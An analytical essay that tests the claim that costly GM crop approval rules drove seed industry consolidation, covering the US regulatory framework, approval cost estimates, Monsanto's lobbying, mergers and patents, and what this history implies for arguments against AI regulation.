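# GM crop approval costs, seed industry consolidation and the warning drawn for AI regulation

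## What is the warning, and how did GM crops come to be regulated?

A genetically modified (GM) crop is one whose genes a developer has changed by genetic engineering, usually by adding DNA from another organism. A trait is the property that the new DNA confers, such as resistance to an insect or to a herbicide (a weedkiller). Most governments that allow GM crops require developers to get approval before farmers may plant them. A small number of companies sell most of the seed, and since the 1990s critics have argued that the approval system is the reason. They say that tests, paperwork and delay drove out small companies and public breeders (those at universities and government institutes) and left the market to a few large companies, above all the American chemical company Monsanto. Opponents of new rules for artificial intelligence now use the same history as a warning.

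In *Chuck Schumer's Hasty Plan To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published in Reason in 2023, Ronald Bailey predicted that AI rules would produce a "Big Tech cartel". He was responding to a plan announced by Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, and based his prediction on the history of GM crops. In Bailey's account, several hundred companies were racing to bring out engineered plants in the 1980s. Activists frightened the public, and officials hurriedly assembled a regulatory system from old pesticide and food laws. The delays and the costs, which Bailey puts at more than $100 million per variety, drove small companies out of business.

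Economists would describe this as a story about barriers to entry. An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, and a barrier to entry is a cost that a newcomer must bear before it can compete with the incumbents. In technology circles people call such a barrier a "moat" when it protects the firms already inside. Bailey's version runs four claims together:

1. Getting a GM crop approved was expensive.
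2. The expense kept small companies and public breeders out.
3. Their absence made a few firms dominant.
4. Rules for AI would work in the same way.

Each of these could be true even if the next were false. For instance, approval might have cost more than a university laboratory could afford, but the seed industry might have consolidated because of mergers and patents instead. Bailey adds that nobody has fallen ill from eating GM food. That bears on whether the rules were worth having, but it doesn't support any claim about market structure.

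### A system built from old laws

The American rules date from the Reagan administration. Committees of Congress began holding hearings on engineered organisms in 1983, and the White House set up a working group in 1984. In *Risk and Regulation*, a law review history of the policy, Marden (2003) writes that officials wanted to protect the country's lead in biotechnology and head off legislation. The group published a draft in December 1984. The final version, the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, appeared on 26 June 1986 and divided oversight among three existing agencies under existing laws. Marden finds three principles in it: agencies would look at the product rather than the process that made it, act only on verifiable scientific risk, and treat GM products as continuous with ordinary ones, so that no new statute was necessary.

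| Agency | Main law it uses | Question it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Agriculture (USDA) | Federal Plant Pest Act of 1957, now part of the Plant Protection Act | Is the crop safe to grow? |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act of 1947 | Is a pesticide that the plant makes, or a new use of a herbicide on it, safe for the environment? |
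| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 | Is the crop safe to eat? |

The old laws were a poor fit for engineered organisms. *Does Regulation Chill Democratic Deliberation?* (Peck, 2013) describes how the EPA classed living organisms as "chemical substances" to bring engineered microbes under a 1976 law on toxic chemicals. A microbiologist conceded to Congress that the definition "grates on the nerves of some scientists". The USDA had authority over plant pests, and it could treat early engineered plants as possible pests because developers used bacteria or viruses to carry new genes into them. When the lawn-care company Scotts instead shot genes into Kentucky bluegrass with a "gene gun", the USDA concluded in 2011 that it had no power over the grass. So in practice the technique often decided whether a developer faced review, despite the framework's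 first principle. Members of Congress proposed purpose-built laws in 1986 and 1990, but neither bill came to a vote.

Officials relied on existing law to make the crop rules that Bailey deplores. This complicates one part of his argument, in which he quotes the engineer John Villasenor's point that existing law already covers many of the harms AI might do, such as racial discrimination in lending. Bailey could reply that the timing differs, since a court applies discrimination law after a harm while a crop developer needs permission before a sale. That reply is fair, but it makes the GM case an argument against approval in advance, not against new legislation as such.

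### From field trial to sale

An insect-resistant maize goes through roughly these steps. The developer first gets the USDA's permission to plant field trials. Once it has the results, it asks the department to find that the plant poses no pest risk and to release it from further control, which people in the industry call deregulation. Because the plant makes its own insecticide, the EPA must register that substance before anyone sells the seed, and must also decide how much of it may remain in food. The FDA evaluates the maize as food and animal feed.

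One plant can fall under all three agencies for different reasons. The White House's *Case Study No. II Bt-Maize* describes MON810, a Monsanto maize with a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) for a protein toxic to certain insects. That protein put the maize under the authority of the EPA, which did most of the regulating. The USDA had authority because the genetic switches Monsanto added with the gene came from a virus and a bacterium that cause plant disease.

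The FDA step has been formally voluntary since 1992, and two accounts describe it in opposite ways. *Biotechnology Food*, a New York Times investigation (Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen, 2001), calls it a generous policy of "self-policing". In *Bootleggers and Biotechs*, Miller and Conko (2003), who think the whole system excessive, call it "voluntary in name only", because the FDA made clear that it expected developers to come to it and could take unsafe food off the market. The two accounts agree on nearly all the facts, including that all the companies went through the process.

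The system has not become much simpler. According to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Simplify Regulation for American Biotechnology Companies*, each agency has its own forms, data requirements and timetable, and developers often submit the same information several times. The USDA adopted faster reviews and some exemptions in 2020, but a federal court threw out the new rule in 2024.

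### Why American approval is not enough

A developer of maize, soybeans or cotton has to satisfy foreign governments too, even if it never sells a seed abroad. Kalaitzandonakes, Giddings and colleagues explain why in *The Impact of Asynchronous Approvals for Biotech Crops* (2016). Regulators approve a particular "event", meaning one insertion of DNA into one plant cell, from which all later plants descend. Once farmers harvest the crop, the developer has no control over where the grain goes, and small amounts of one lot get mixed into another in grain elevators, trains and ships. Most importing countries tolerate no trace of an event they have not approved. The developer therefore has to prepare a dossier for every country where the grain might plausibly end up, each with its own procedure and pace.

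A country can reject large quantities of imports if they contain a GM crop it has not approved. In 2013 and 2014 Chinese inspectors found a maize called MIR 162 in shipments from the United States. American farmers could legally grow it, but China had not yet approved it and turned away more than 1.25 million tonnes of maize and maize by-products.

Europe was the hardest big market for GM crops. European authorities took a precautionary approach, treating the novelty of genetic engineering as a reason for care in itself, and stopped authorising new GM crops from the late 1990s. Marden records that the United States took the dispute to the World Trade Organization in May 2003.

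This complicates the first of the four claims. Bailey attributes the cost of approval to the 1986 US framework, but even if the US had abolished its own rules, a company with an export crop would still have needed approval from the EU and China.

### Accident or design?

According to Bailey, the regulators' caution unintentionally excluded small firms and left the market to very large ones. He describes the regulators as "well-meaning" people who feared that an alarmed Congress would do something worse and hoped that acting quickly would bring crops to market sooner.

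Henry Miller thinks that large companies wanted rules specific to GM crops. Miller, a physician who handled biotechnology at the FDA from 1979 to 1994 and then moved to the Hoover Institution, has been making this case for three decades. He is alleging regulatory capture, which occurs when a regulator or a rule comes to serve the firms it is meant to control. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Biotech Woes…and the Culprits* says that Monsanto and Calgene led a few companies in asking officials for rules specific to gene-splicing in the mid-1980s, and that "at least part" of their motive was to keep competitors out. Miller sometimes gives a more innocent explanation. *Tales of Woe* (Miller 2019) blames timid and self-interested regulators, whose excess caution harmed small developers.

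An expensive rule excludes small firms whether or not its sponsors intended it to, so the first three claims can be true in either case. But the lesson for later rule-makers depends on intent. If the exclusion was accidental, any costly approval scheme is suspect, even one that the biggest firms oppose. If it was deliberate, support from the biggest firms is itself a warning sign.

### What Monsanto asked for

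The best-known evidence for design is an investigation by Eichenwald and colleagues, which reports that four Monsanto executives visited Vice President George Bush at the White House in late 1986 and asked for regulation. "There were no products at the time," one of them, Leonard Guarraia, recalled. "But we bugged him for regulation." The Genetic Literacy Project's *Lies, damn lies and genetic engineering* treats the reporting as proof of regulatory capture by companies that wanted strict rules to keep out start-ups.

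The reporters, however, write that the executives wanted government guidelines because they thought these would calm a public growing nervous about the new science. Without them, the executives feared, wary consumers might ruin the whole investment. Hope that regulation would reassure the public was common in Washington that year. Peck notes that Don Fuqua, the House sponsor of the 1986 bill, told colleagues that visible testing would give the public confidence in the products.

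President Reagan had approved the framework by 20 June 1986 (White House, 1986), so a meeting in late 1986 cannot have produced it. The meeting may still have influenced how the agencies filled in the details, since the USDA did not issue its rule on field tests until June 1987.

Monsanto had in any case started lobbying earlier. Eichenwald and colleagues describe a meeting at which William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA until early 1985, doubted that his agency should have any role in field tests. People who attended said that Monsanto's executives overcame his doubts by raising the prospect of congressional hearings on crops that make their own pesticides. This is good evidence that the company pushed for federal oversight while officials were still designing it, but it used the same argument as Bailey, that Congress would act if officials did not act first.

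Industry had a third reason to want rules, which was legal clarity. In September 1986 the Industrial Biotechnology Association, a trade group, endorsed the framework. The Christian Science Monitor's *Biotech companies `flash a thumbs-up' on US guidelines* reported that companies wanted public confidence and also wanted to know which of many laws applied to them. David Kingsbury, who led the White House working group, denied any direct industry input. That denial is hard to accept fully, since Peck found testimony that the association had received a draft of the EPA's guidelines before the government released the final version.

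There is first-hand evidence for the public reassurance explanation, both from Guarraia and from a company document. Eichenwald and colleagues obtained a Monsanto strategy draft of 13 October 1986 in which a committee listed the obstacles ahead. The obstacles they report include organised environmental opposition, opportunistic politicians, ill-informed reporters and some real ethical questions, but not rival companies. That omission is weak evidence, because the committee was planning how to introduce biotechnology to the public, and any written plan to hamper competitors would probably have been in another file.

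Several facts fit poorly with a steady plan to keep barriers high. Calgene, which Miller's side names beside Monsanto as a leader of the request, was one of the start-ups that regulation supposedly destroyed. Around the same time, the EPA refused Monsanto permission for a small field trial of an engineered soil bacterium, saying that public opinion was not ready, and Monsanto shut down the whole research programme. That story comes from Miller, who had told the New York Times in 2001 that the agencies did "exactly what big agribusiness has asked them to do". In the early 1990s, under new management and with products nearing the market, Monsanto pressed for lighter rules and got the FDA's 1992 policy. A company trying to keep competitors out would have had little reason to do that. Monsanto's conduct is consistent with wanting official endorsement while the public was nervous, and speed once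 it had something to sell.

### The fight over the Walsh rider

The strongest evidence for protection comes from 1995, when James Walsh, a Republican congressman, attached a rider to the EPA's funding bill that would have stopped the agency from regulating Bt plants. He expected the industry to thank him, but according to Mother Jones' *Paid Protection* (1997), Monsanto's lobbyists called his office several times a day to object, while scientists and smaller firms supported him. Miller's essay *Why Government Is the Problem (and What to Do about It)* adds that Monsanto and the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), the successor to the earlier trade groups, pressed a society of food scientists to drop its support. The House and Senate dropped the rider during negotiations.

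BIO disputed Miller's reading of its dealings with the EPA. In *BIO Responds To Miller*, a reply to an October 1995 essay, its president, Carl Feldbaum, wrote that BIO had asked the EPA to narrow its oversight of plant pesticides, and that every member company developing GM crops, "large and small", had approved that position. Feldbaum and Mother Jones can both be right, since a small firm might approve a request for narrower rules and still prefer to have none. But it would be odd for companies that wanted regulation to keep out competitors to ask for narrower rules. Miller answers that the EPA's exemptions favoured companies already far along, and he gives the example of plants carrying a gene for a virus's coat protein. That example partly weakens his argument, because a public team led from Cornell used the same technique to make the Rainbow papaya, which all three agencies had cleared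 by 1997.

The Walsh fight doesn't clearly show which of the two motives was at work, because the rider would have removed both the EPA's stamp of approval and the EPA's costs. An aide to the House Appropriations Committee told Mother Jones that the lobbyists threatened to bring environmentalists into the fight, warning that "the greens will come out" if people came to see the rider as harmful to the environment. But a company with either motive could have used that threat to put pressure on Walsh. The USDA and the FDA would still have reviewed the plants, so some official reassurance would have survived without the EPA, which makes the company's vehemence look a little more like self-protection. Mother Jones asserts that big firms wanted to squeeze out small ones, but the witness it quotes on the motive is Miller, and Miller and Conko infer the motive largely from who gained. Better evidence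 would be Monsanto's response to a proposal that kept the EPA's approval but made it cheaper for small applicants, or a memo in which the company judged the rules by their effect on rivals.

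## What does approval cost, and who was priced out?

The approval cost of a GM crop is what a developer spends on tests, dossiers and fees to get it authorised. The total trait cost also includes finding a useful gene, getting it to work in the plant and breeding it into seed that farmers will buy. Bailey's figure of "more than $100 million" roughly matches the total trait cost. Estimates of the approval cost alone range from about $50,000, for insect-resistant cotton in China, to about $43 million, for a crop that a multinational company wants to sell worldwide.

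### Where the numbers come from

Companies rarely publish what they spend on approval. *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs* (Phillips and Williams, 2023) suggests that they see skill at getting through the process as a competitive advantage and don't want rivals to copy it. For the big crops, outsiders have mostly had to rely on what the companies chose to share.

*Costs of Regulating Transgenic Pest-Protected Plants* (Lichtenberg, 2000), an appendix to a National Research Council report, gives some early figures. It cites an EPA estimate of $64,000 to $1.07 million for testing a plant that makes its own pesticide. Unpublished Monsanto figures for Bt maize were much higher, at nearly $3.8 million plus 21.5 person-years of staff time.

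Much of the later literature relies on Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford's *Compliance Costs for Regulatory Approval of New Biotech Crops* (2006), a book chapter followed by a 2007 journal article. They interviewed scientists and regulatory staff, reviewed ten years of maize dossiers, and priced each kind of test using confidential data from several large biotech companies. They estimated compliance costs of roughly $6 million to $15 million for an insect-resistant or herbicide-tolerant maize, excluding the cost of delay. A 2007 summary of the same title by ISAAA, a non-profit that promotes biotech crops, attributes 60% of the variable costs to laboratory work on the plant's tissue, composition, new protein and inserted DNA.

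CropLife International, the trade federation of the big seed and pesticide companies, has paid for two surveys of its members. The consultancy Phillips McDougall ran the first in 2011, with six companies. The consultancy's *R&D trends in Crop Protection* (2012) gives an average total cost of $136 million per trait, including $17.9 million for regulatory science and $17.2 million for registration. Approval therefore cost $35.1 million, or 26% of the total.

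A second consultancy, AgbioInvestor, repeated the study in 2022 with four companies. According to its report, *Time and Cost of New Agrochemical Product Discovery, Development and Registration*, the total cost had fallen by $21 million in ten years, but the time to market had grown from 13.1 to 16.5 years. *Genome Editing, R&D, and Heterogeneous Regulatory Regimes* (Beghin, This and Jones, 2024) reproduces the figures for each stage. Approval cost $43.2 million, or 38% of the $115 million total. That was about $8 million more than ten years earlier, while the combined cost of the other stages had fallen by about $29 million.

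| Estimate | Source of the data | Coverage | Approval cost | Total trait cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg | Unpublished Monsanto figures | Bt maize | $3.8 million plus staff time | $10–25 million for development |
| Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues | Dossiers, interviews, confidential company data | Bt or herbicide-tolerant maize | About $6–15 million | Not estimated |
| Phillips McDougall | Six companies, paid for by CropLife | One trait, grown in two countries and imported by at least five | $35.1 million | $136 million |
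| AgbioInvestor | Four companies, paid for by CropLife | Same | $43.2 million | $115 million |

CropLife wants lighter and more uniform rules, and outsiders can't check the averages. Approval costs are also hard to separate from development costs. Phillips and Williams point out that earlier stages, such as field testing, produce evidence that ends up in the dossier, which would make $35.1 million too low. On the other hand, a careful company would run some of the safety tests even if no regulator required them. The bigger limitation is that both surveys cover multinationals launching commodity crops worldwide, so they are a poor guide to what a university would need to spend on a fruit for one country.

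### Why the estimates differ so much

Phillips and Williams collected 49 estimates of approval costs for maize, cotton and soybeans, which averaged $7.8 million for one trait in one market. In their regression, approval cost more for food crops than for cotton, and more in exporting countries than in importing ones. Estimates made after the approval process had begun or finished were about eight times as high as forecasts made beforehand, a gap they attributed to optimism in the forecasts. The type of trait made no significant difference to the cost.

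These results depend heavily on one study. Of the 49 figures, 36 are the low and high ends of the maize ranges from Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues, for two traits in nine markets. All 36 are after-the-fact estimates and concern food, so the regression largely compares one study with the rest. The other 13 figures average about $0.9 million. Among them, the after-the-fact estimates average about $0.7 million, less than the forecasts' $1.1 million, so the evidence that the forecasts were optimistic disappears when the 36 are removed. Phillips and Williams call the work provisional because they doubt that all the estimates are independent.

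There is probably some double counting too. The estimates for Bt maize are almost identical in Argentina, Australia, China, Japan and the Philippines, ranging from $6.64 million to about $14.5 million in each. A separate estimate for Bt maize in the Philippines is $1.7 million. The most likely explanation for the near-identical figures is that most of the money pays for one body of evidence, which the company then submits everywhere. AgBioWorld, a pro-biotechnology site, gives company estimates of $7 million to $15 million for clearing a Bt maize in three growing countries and their main export markets. If that is right, $7.8 million is closer to the cost of a whole set of approvals than of one, and Phillips and Williams shouldn't have multiplied it by seven markets to reach $55 million.

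The cost of approval also depends on local prices. A 90-day feeding trial on rats cost $250,000 to $300,000 in the United States and $14,500 in China, according to figures compiled by Bayer, Norton and Falck-Zepeda (2008) in *The Cost of Biotechnology Regulation in the Philippines*.

### The $100 million approval

In both the 2011 and 2022 industry surveys, the figure above $100 million is the total cost, of which approval is only a part. Confusing the two is common, even among specialists. Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth wrote in a 2025 journal article, *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology*, that approval costs "soared past $100 million" and forced out public developers and smaller firms. They cite the 2022 survey, in which approval cost $43.2 million.

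The $136 million is easily mistaken for the cost of regulation because CropLife Australia (2011), announcing the first survey, led with that figure and then called the regulatory phase the longest and most costly. No other single phase took longer or cost more, but about three-quarters of the money was spent outside the regulatory phase. The seed company Bayer (2023) correctly gives $115 million as the cost of the whole path from concept to launch.

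Bailey's "per variety" is also wrong for most crops. The surveys count traits, and breeders can cross one approved trait into many varieties. Lichtenberg noted in 2000 that single Bt genes were already in dozens of varieties.

Correcting the figure weakens the first claim in the warning but doesn't refute it, because a university department or a start-up can't easily find $35 million, or even $7 million. The second claim depends on whether the crop could ever earn the money back.

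### Why small crops suffer most

The developer pays about the same for approval whether farmers plant the seed on a thousand acres or ten million, so the cost per acre is higher for a crop with a small market.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a trait earns its developer $10 an acre each year for ten years, and that the developer discounts future income at 10% a year. The present value of one acre planted every year is then

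$10 × (1 − 1.1⁻¹⁰) / 0.1 ≈ $61.45.

Dividing the approval cost by $61.45 gives the acreage the trait needs in each of the ten years. The comparison below uses the 1997 US plantings listed by Lichtenberg.

| Approval cost | Acres needed each year | Share of US maize (80.2 million acres) | Share of US sugar beets (1.5 million) | Share of US autumn potatoes (1.4 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35.1 million | 571,000 | 0.7% | 38% | 41% |
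| $7 million | 114,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 8% |

Either sum would be small for a maize developer, but a potato developer facing the larger one would need two-fifths of the national crop to pay for approval, before recovering any research costs.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a trait earns $10 an acre. Farmers spent about $29 an acre on maize seed in 1997, $44 on sugar beet seed and $156 on seed potatoes, so a trait in a high-value crop could probably earn more. At $40 an acre, the potato developer needs only a tenth of the crop. Developers also have fixed costs besides approval. Companies in the 2022 survey spent $71.8 million on everything except approval, and recovering that at $10 an acre would take 83% of US potato land. Even if approval were free, a small developer would have to spend much less than the multinationals.

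Lichtenberg calculated that a plant breeder needed sales of about $45,000 a year from a new strawberry or raspberry variety to break even, and that full EPA testing of an unfamiliar gene could add $620,000 or more. He expected small firms to pay more for the same approval, since large companies already employed people who knew the rules and the EPA's staff.

Approval may also cost more than a company can earn back in a small country. Phillips and Williams assumed earnings of $10 a hectare and found at least 40 maize-growing countries where a company was unlikely to recover even the lowest approval cost within ten years. They think this explains many of the missing approvals. Regulators have explicitly rejected few if any GM crops on safety grounds, but in many small markets nobody has applied.

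### The cost of waiting

Delay makes this worse because the developer spends the money long before earning it back. If the company in the example pays its $35.1 million and then waits three years for its first sale, it needs 760,000 acres a year instead of 571,000.

Bayer (an economist, not the seed company) and colleagues compared the cost of approval delays with the direct costs of approval for four crops under development at public institutions in the Philippines. They estimated the costs from documents and interviews, then modelled the gains to farmers and consumers over 20 years.

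| Crop | Research cost | Approval cost | Net benefit lost if approval takes one more year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect-resistant aubergine | $580,000 | $475,000 | $5.8 million |
| Virus-resistant tomato | $434,000 | $475,000 | $6.1 million |
| Insect-resistant rice | $889,000 | $691,000 | $26.4 million |
| Virus-resistant papaya | $120,000 | $250,000 | $24.4 million |

They describe approval costs as similar to research costs or smaller. That is true of the aubergine and the rice, but approval cost slightly more than research for the tomato and twice as much for the papaya, whose developers had imported most of the science. In every case, a one-year delay mattered far more than either cost. Even their highest assumed approval costs reduced the net benefit by only 1% to 7%, whereas a three-year delay reduced it by 93% for the tomato.

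Some delays had mundane causes. The national biosafety committee met once a month, so any question could delay an application by a month. Developers had to destroy each generation of plants after testing it, and if the committee later asked about an earlier generation, they had to start again and grow three more generations, which took three years for papaya.

Most of the lost millions in this study would have gone to Filipino farmers and consumers, and little to the developers. The study is therefore good evidence that slow approval harms the public, but weaker evidence that delay drives developers away, though Bayer and colleagues add that small firms and public institutes have less cash to support them while they wait.

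In USDA-funded work, Beghin and colleagues looked more directly at the developer's decision. They estimated how much a gene-edited crop, which carries targeted changes to the plant's own DNA, must earn each year to break even under GM rules and under the lighter rules for conventional breeding. They used three sets of costs, drawn from a survey of experts, the 2022 industry figures, and French data on wine grapes. With the industry figures, the crop had to earn $31.1 million a year under GM rules and $11.3 million under the lighter ones. Across the three sets, the break-even amount was 2.48 to 2.76 times as high under GM rules.

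Approval accounts for only part of that gap. Beghin and colleagues also assume that a crop under GM rules reaches farmers more slowly and costs more to launch, because shoppers and food processors are wary of it. In the expert survey, regulating a crop as GM adds $10 million and six years. Approval accounts for $7 million and four years of that, and the launch for the rest. For the industry case, Beghin and colleagues had to assume the costs under the lighter rules, since the companies reported only on GM traits.

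### Who dropped out

Universities and government institutes helped invent crop biotechnology. *Regulatory Barriers to the Development of Innovative Agricultural Biotechnology by Small Businesses* (2018), from the American agricultural science council CAST, says these institutions ran many of the earliest field trials and produced some of the first approved crops, but that regulation has since shut them out almost entirely. One of the experts listed in the paper works for the company that developed the Arctic apple, so CAST is partly describing its own contributors' troubles.

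The breakdown of approvals by type of developer fits that account. Lubieniechi and colleagues count 147 approvals in Canada in a category that includes GM crops. Multinationals developed 131 of these plants (89%), small and medium-sized firms developed 15, and public breeders developed one. In Argentina, foreign multinationals hold 90% of approvals, domestic firms and public institutions together hold 8%, and small foreign firms hold 2%.

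But public breeders already had a small share of field trials before approval became so expensive. Lichtenberg's figures show that public institutions and non-profits accounted for only 11% of the field trials that the USDA allowed between 1987 and May 1999, although public breeders made up 32% of American plant-breeding effort in 1994. A field trial needs much less paperwork than a commercial release. Either public scientists lacked the money and the genes to compete, or they expected approval to cost too much and didn't start. The counts don't show which, but they do suggest that approval costs weren't the whole reason for the public sector's small share.

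A public-sector team won approval for the virus-resistant Rainbow papaya in the 1990s. It helped that the EPA considered the papaya's added protein familiar, since viral coat proteins occur naturally in most plants. The EPA's highest estimate for the cost of testing such products was about $1 million. The University of Saskatchewan got a GM flax approved in the same era. More recent public successes have come mainly in developing countries, including an aubergine in Bangladesh and a cowpea in Nigeria and Ghana. Governments can make approval more affordable, as China and India do by subsidising the costs for government institutes and local companies.

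Two small firms also reached the American market, but slowly. *USDA Regulations Stifle Innovation*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours lighter rules, describes both cases. Okanagan Specialty Fruits, a Canadian company, made the Arctic apple, which doesn't brown when cut. It petitioned the USDA in 2010, waited about four years for clearance, and made its first sales in November 2017, after more than 20 years of development and review. The company has to engineer each apple variety separately, so it had to go back to the USDA for every new one. Two of these follow-up reviews took more than eight months and more than 13 months. Under the USDA's faster 2020 rules, two more took 35 and 56 days.

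The purple tomato is better evidence that the rules themselves changed what a small firm did. Cathie Martin, a plant scientist at the John Innes Centre in England, engineered it to contain more of the pigments found in blueberries, and started a company, Norfolk Plant Sciences, to sell it. To avoid the USDA's petition process, the company planned to grow the tomatoes only in sealed greenhouses, which raised its costs and limited its output. After the 2020 rules made approval easier, it applied to grow the same tomatoes outdoors. The USDA approved the tomato in 2022, and home gardeners could buy seeds in 2024.

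### Or did shoppers refuse them?

Specialty crops might have failed anyway, because supermarkets, processors and shoppers didn't want GM food. Developers did try to produce them, and potatoes and tomatoes each made up 9% of private field trials up to 1999, but Americans can buy only seven kinds of GM fruit and vegetable today. According to a study described in UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations*, regulatory changes reduced the flow of crops with better nutrition or ripening to a trickle. That is hard to establish from timing, because public hostility can lead to strict rules and weak demand at the same time.

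Crops that had already won approval can help separate the two explanations. By then the developer has spent the money and can't get it back, so if the crop still doesn't sell, the cause is something else. The German company BASF spent 13 years getting a GM potato through the European system and withdrew it after two years of limited production. In the United States, the Breakthrough Institute concedes that most of the seven approved kinds of produce aren't widely available. Approval costs can't explain that directly, although years of delay may have left some products out of date.

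Sugar beets and potatoes cover almost the same area in the United States, so a fixed approval cost should weigh about equally on both. GM sugar beets spread quickly after 2008 and are now standard, while GM potatoes remain a niche product. Beet growers may have had more to gain from herbicide tolerance, since they spent nearly three times as much per acre on farm chemicals as maize growers did. It probably also mattered that shoppers buy beets as sugar but potatoes as potatoes. GM sugar beets succeeded despite a small market and a high approval cost, but they had a large developer and buyers who didn't object.

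## Did approval costs make a few seed firms dominant, or did something else?

The largest few firms' share of the American seed market rose a great deal after GM crops arrived in the mid-1990s. That timing fits the warning's third claim, that approval costs made a few firms dominant. But in the same years, courts allowed patents on plants, and companies that owned traits bought seed companies. Approval costs probably limited the number of firms that develop GM traits, but they explain much less about who sells the seed.

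### Who sells the seed

MacDonald, Dong and Fuglie (2023), in *Concentration and Competition in U.S. Agribusiness*, compiled market shares for the USDA from commercial surveys and, for cotton, from government records of planted area. Adding up the four largest firms they list gives these totals:

| US seed market | 2000–03 | 2008–11 | 2016–17 | 2018–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 57% | 79% | 80% | 84% |
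| Soybeans | 47% | 70% | 75% | 78% |
| Cotton | 88% | 95% | 92% | 94% |

The last figures for maize and soybeans are estimates, which simply combine the 2016–17 shares of firms that later merged.

Monsanto entered the seed business largely by buying other companies. Between 1996 and 1998 it bought the biotech start-up Calgene, the maize breeder Holden's, and the seed companies Asgrow and DeKalb. It bought the vegetable seed company Seminis in 2005 and Delta & Pine Land, the leading cotton seed company, in 2007. Its share of American maize seed sales rose from 11% in 2000–03 to 34% in 2008–11.

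By 2015 six firms dominated the world market for seeds and farm chemicals, and five of them then took part in mergers. ChemChina, a Chinese state-owned company, bought Syngenta in 2017. Dow and DuPont merged the same year and later spun off their farm businesses as Corteva. Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. Bayer and Corteva now account for about 72% of American maize seed and 66% of soybean seed.

Monsanto licensed its traits to other seed companies, so its influence went well beyond its own seed sales. In 2009 American farmers planted seed with Monsanto traits on 95% of soybean acres, although the company sold less than 30% of the seed.

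The distinction between traits and seed matters for the warning because the developer of a trait normally pays to get it approved, and a seed company can then license the trait without going through the whole process itself. Americot, a cotton seed company, had under 1% of the American market in 2004–07 and 27% in 2018–20, selling varieties that contained other companies' traits. Nearly all American cotton is GM, so approval costs didn't stop a small firm from becoming a large seller of GM seed. They are a much more plausible barrier for a firm that wants to develop its own traits, as Monsanto did.

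### The case that approval costs did it

Approval costs could favor large firms because they are sunk costs, which a developer can't recover if the crop fails. A firm with large sales can survive a few such losses, but a small one may have to leave the industry. In *Regulation and the Structure of Biotechnology Industries*, Heisey and Schimmelpfennig (2006) accept that rising approval costs could have this effect, but conclude that other influences on costs and revenues are more likely to explain the consolidation up to that time.

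They also raise the possibility that causation runs partly the other way, with large firms helping to bring about strict rules. Large firms have more to gain from shaping the rules and more money to spend on it. Among the big crop biotech companies, those with higher sales or research budgets tended to spend more on lobbying and campaign contributions. Strict rules and large firms could go together even if the rules had not made the firms large.

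Their conclusion is now 20 years old. It predates the industry surveys that put the cost of approval at $35 million and then $43 million, as well as part of the rise in concentration in the maize seed market. It is therefore good evidence about the 1990s but weaker evidence about the years since.

The evidence on the other side consists mostly of counts over time. The number of independent crop biotech companies fell from about 600 in 1996 to 250 in 2006. Over roughly the same period, the average time the USDA took to decide on a petition rose from 5.9 months in the second half of the 1990s to 13.9 months in the next five years. The Competitive Enterprise Institute also says that four companies accounted for 57% of research on GM crops by early 2003, and that almost all the start-ups of the 1980s had gone.

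These figures show two things happening together. Showing that one caused the other would require separating the firms that gave up because of approval costs from those whose science failed, whose investors lost patience, or whose owners accepted a good offer. The number of firms also tends to fall as a new industry matures, and this has happened in many industries without an approval system. *Biotechnology R&D Races, Industry Structure, and Public and Private Sector Research Orientation* followed two competitions to develop GM crops and found that the number of organisations taking part rose and then fell in a bell curve.

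The timing also weakens the argument that approval costs drove consolidation. Monsanto had bought Holden's, Asgrow and DeKalb by 1998, when the USDA was deciding petitions in about six months and approval of a Bt maize cost under $4 million plus staff time, by Monsanto's own figures. It's hard to believe that costs of that size forced established seed companies to sell.

A defender of the warning could reply that approval costs reduce competition by causing mergers. A start-up that can't afford to take its trait through approval sells itself to a company that can, so it shows up in the statistics as a merger instead of a bankruptcy. This argument works well for biotech start-ups, which means mergers and approval costs are not always competing explanations. It works less well for the seed companies, which could license approved traits, or for Calgene, which had already got several crops through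 the American system when Monsanto bought it.

### Patents

Before 1970, public institutions did most American plant breeding. Farmers could replant part of their harvest or sell it to neighbours as seed, so a company that improved a variety had trouble making money from it. Maize was the main exception, because most maize seed is a cross between two parent lines, called a hybrid, and seed saved from a hybrid crop performs poorly. Farmers therefore buy new seed every year, and the company can keep the parent lines secret.

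The law gradually gave breeders of other crops similar control, as Fuglie and MacDonald (2023) describe in *Expanded Intellectual Property Protections for Crop Seeds Increase Innovation and Market Power*. A 1970 act created certificates that stopped others from selling a protected variety, but still let farmers save seed and let rival breeders use the variety to develop new ones. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on biotechnology inventions, a 1985 ruling extended them to GM traits in crops, and in 2001 the Supreme Court confirmed that companies could patent whole varieties. An ordinary patent has neither of the 1970 act's exemptions, so a rival needs a licence even to breed from the plant.

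By MacDonald and colleagues' count, Bayer, Corteva and Syngenta, together with the firms they absorbed, hold 86% of American patents on new varieties of the main GM crops and 35% of those on other crops. These shares are consistent with patents shutting out newcomers, but they don't prove it, because the companies that sell most of the seed would file most of the patents anyway.

A current lawsuit shows more directly how patents can obstruct a newcomer. Corteva sued Inari, a gene-editing start-up, in 2023. It accuses Inari of obtaining Corteva's protected seeds from a public depository, sending them abroad and editing them for commercial use. According to ip fray's *DOJ-ATR filed statement in seed patent case without antitrust claim* (2026), the case began with one patent, grew to five patents and hundreds of variety certificates, and was set for trial in September 2026.

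The Justice Department filed its own brief, the *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026), in May 2026. In exchange for a patent, an inventor who can't fully describe a plant in writing has to deposit seed where the public can get it. On that basis, the department argues only that ordering the seed and sequencing its DNA to learn what the patent covers cannot be infringement. It takes no position on whether Inari went further.

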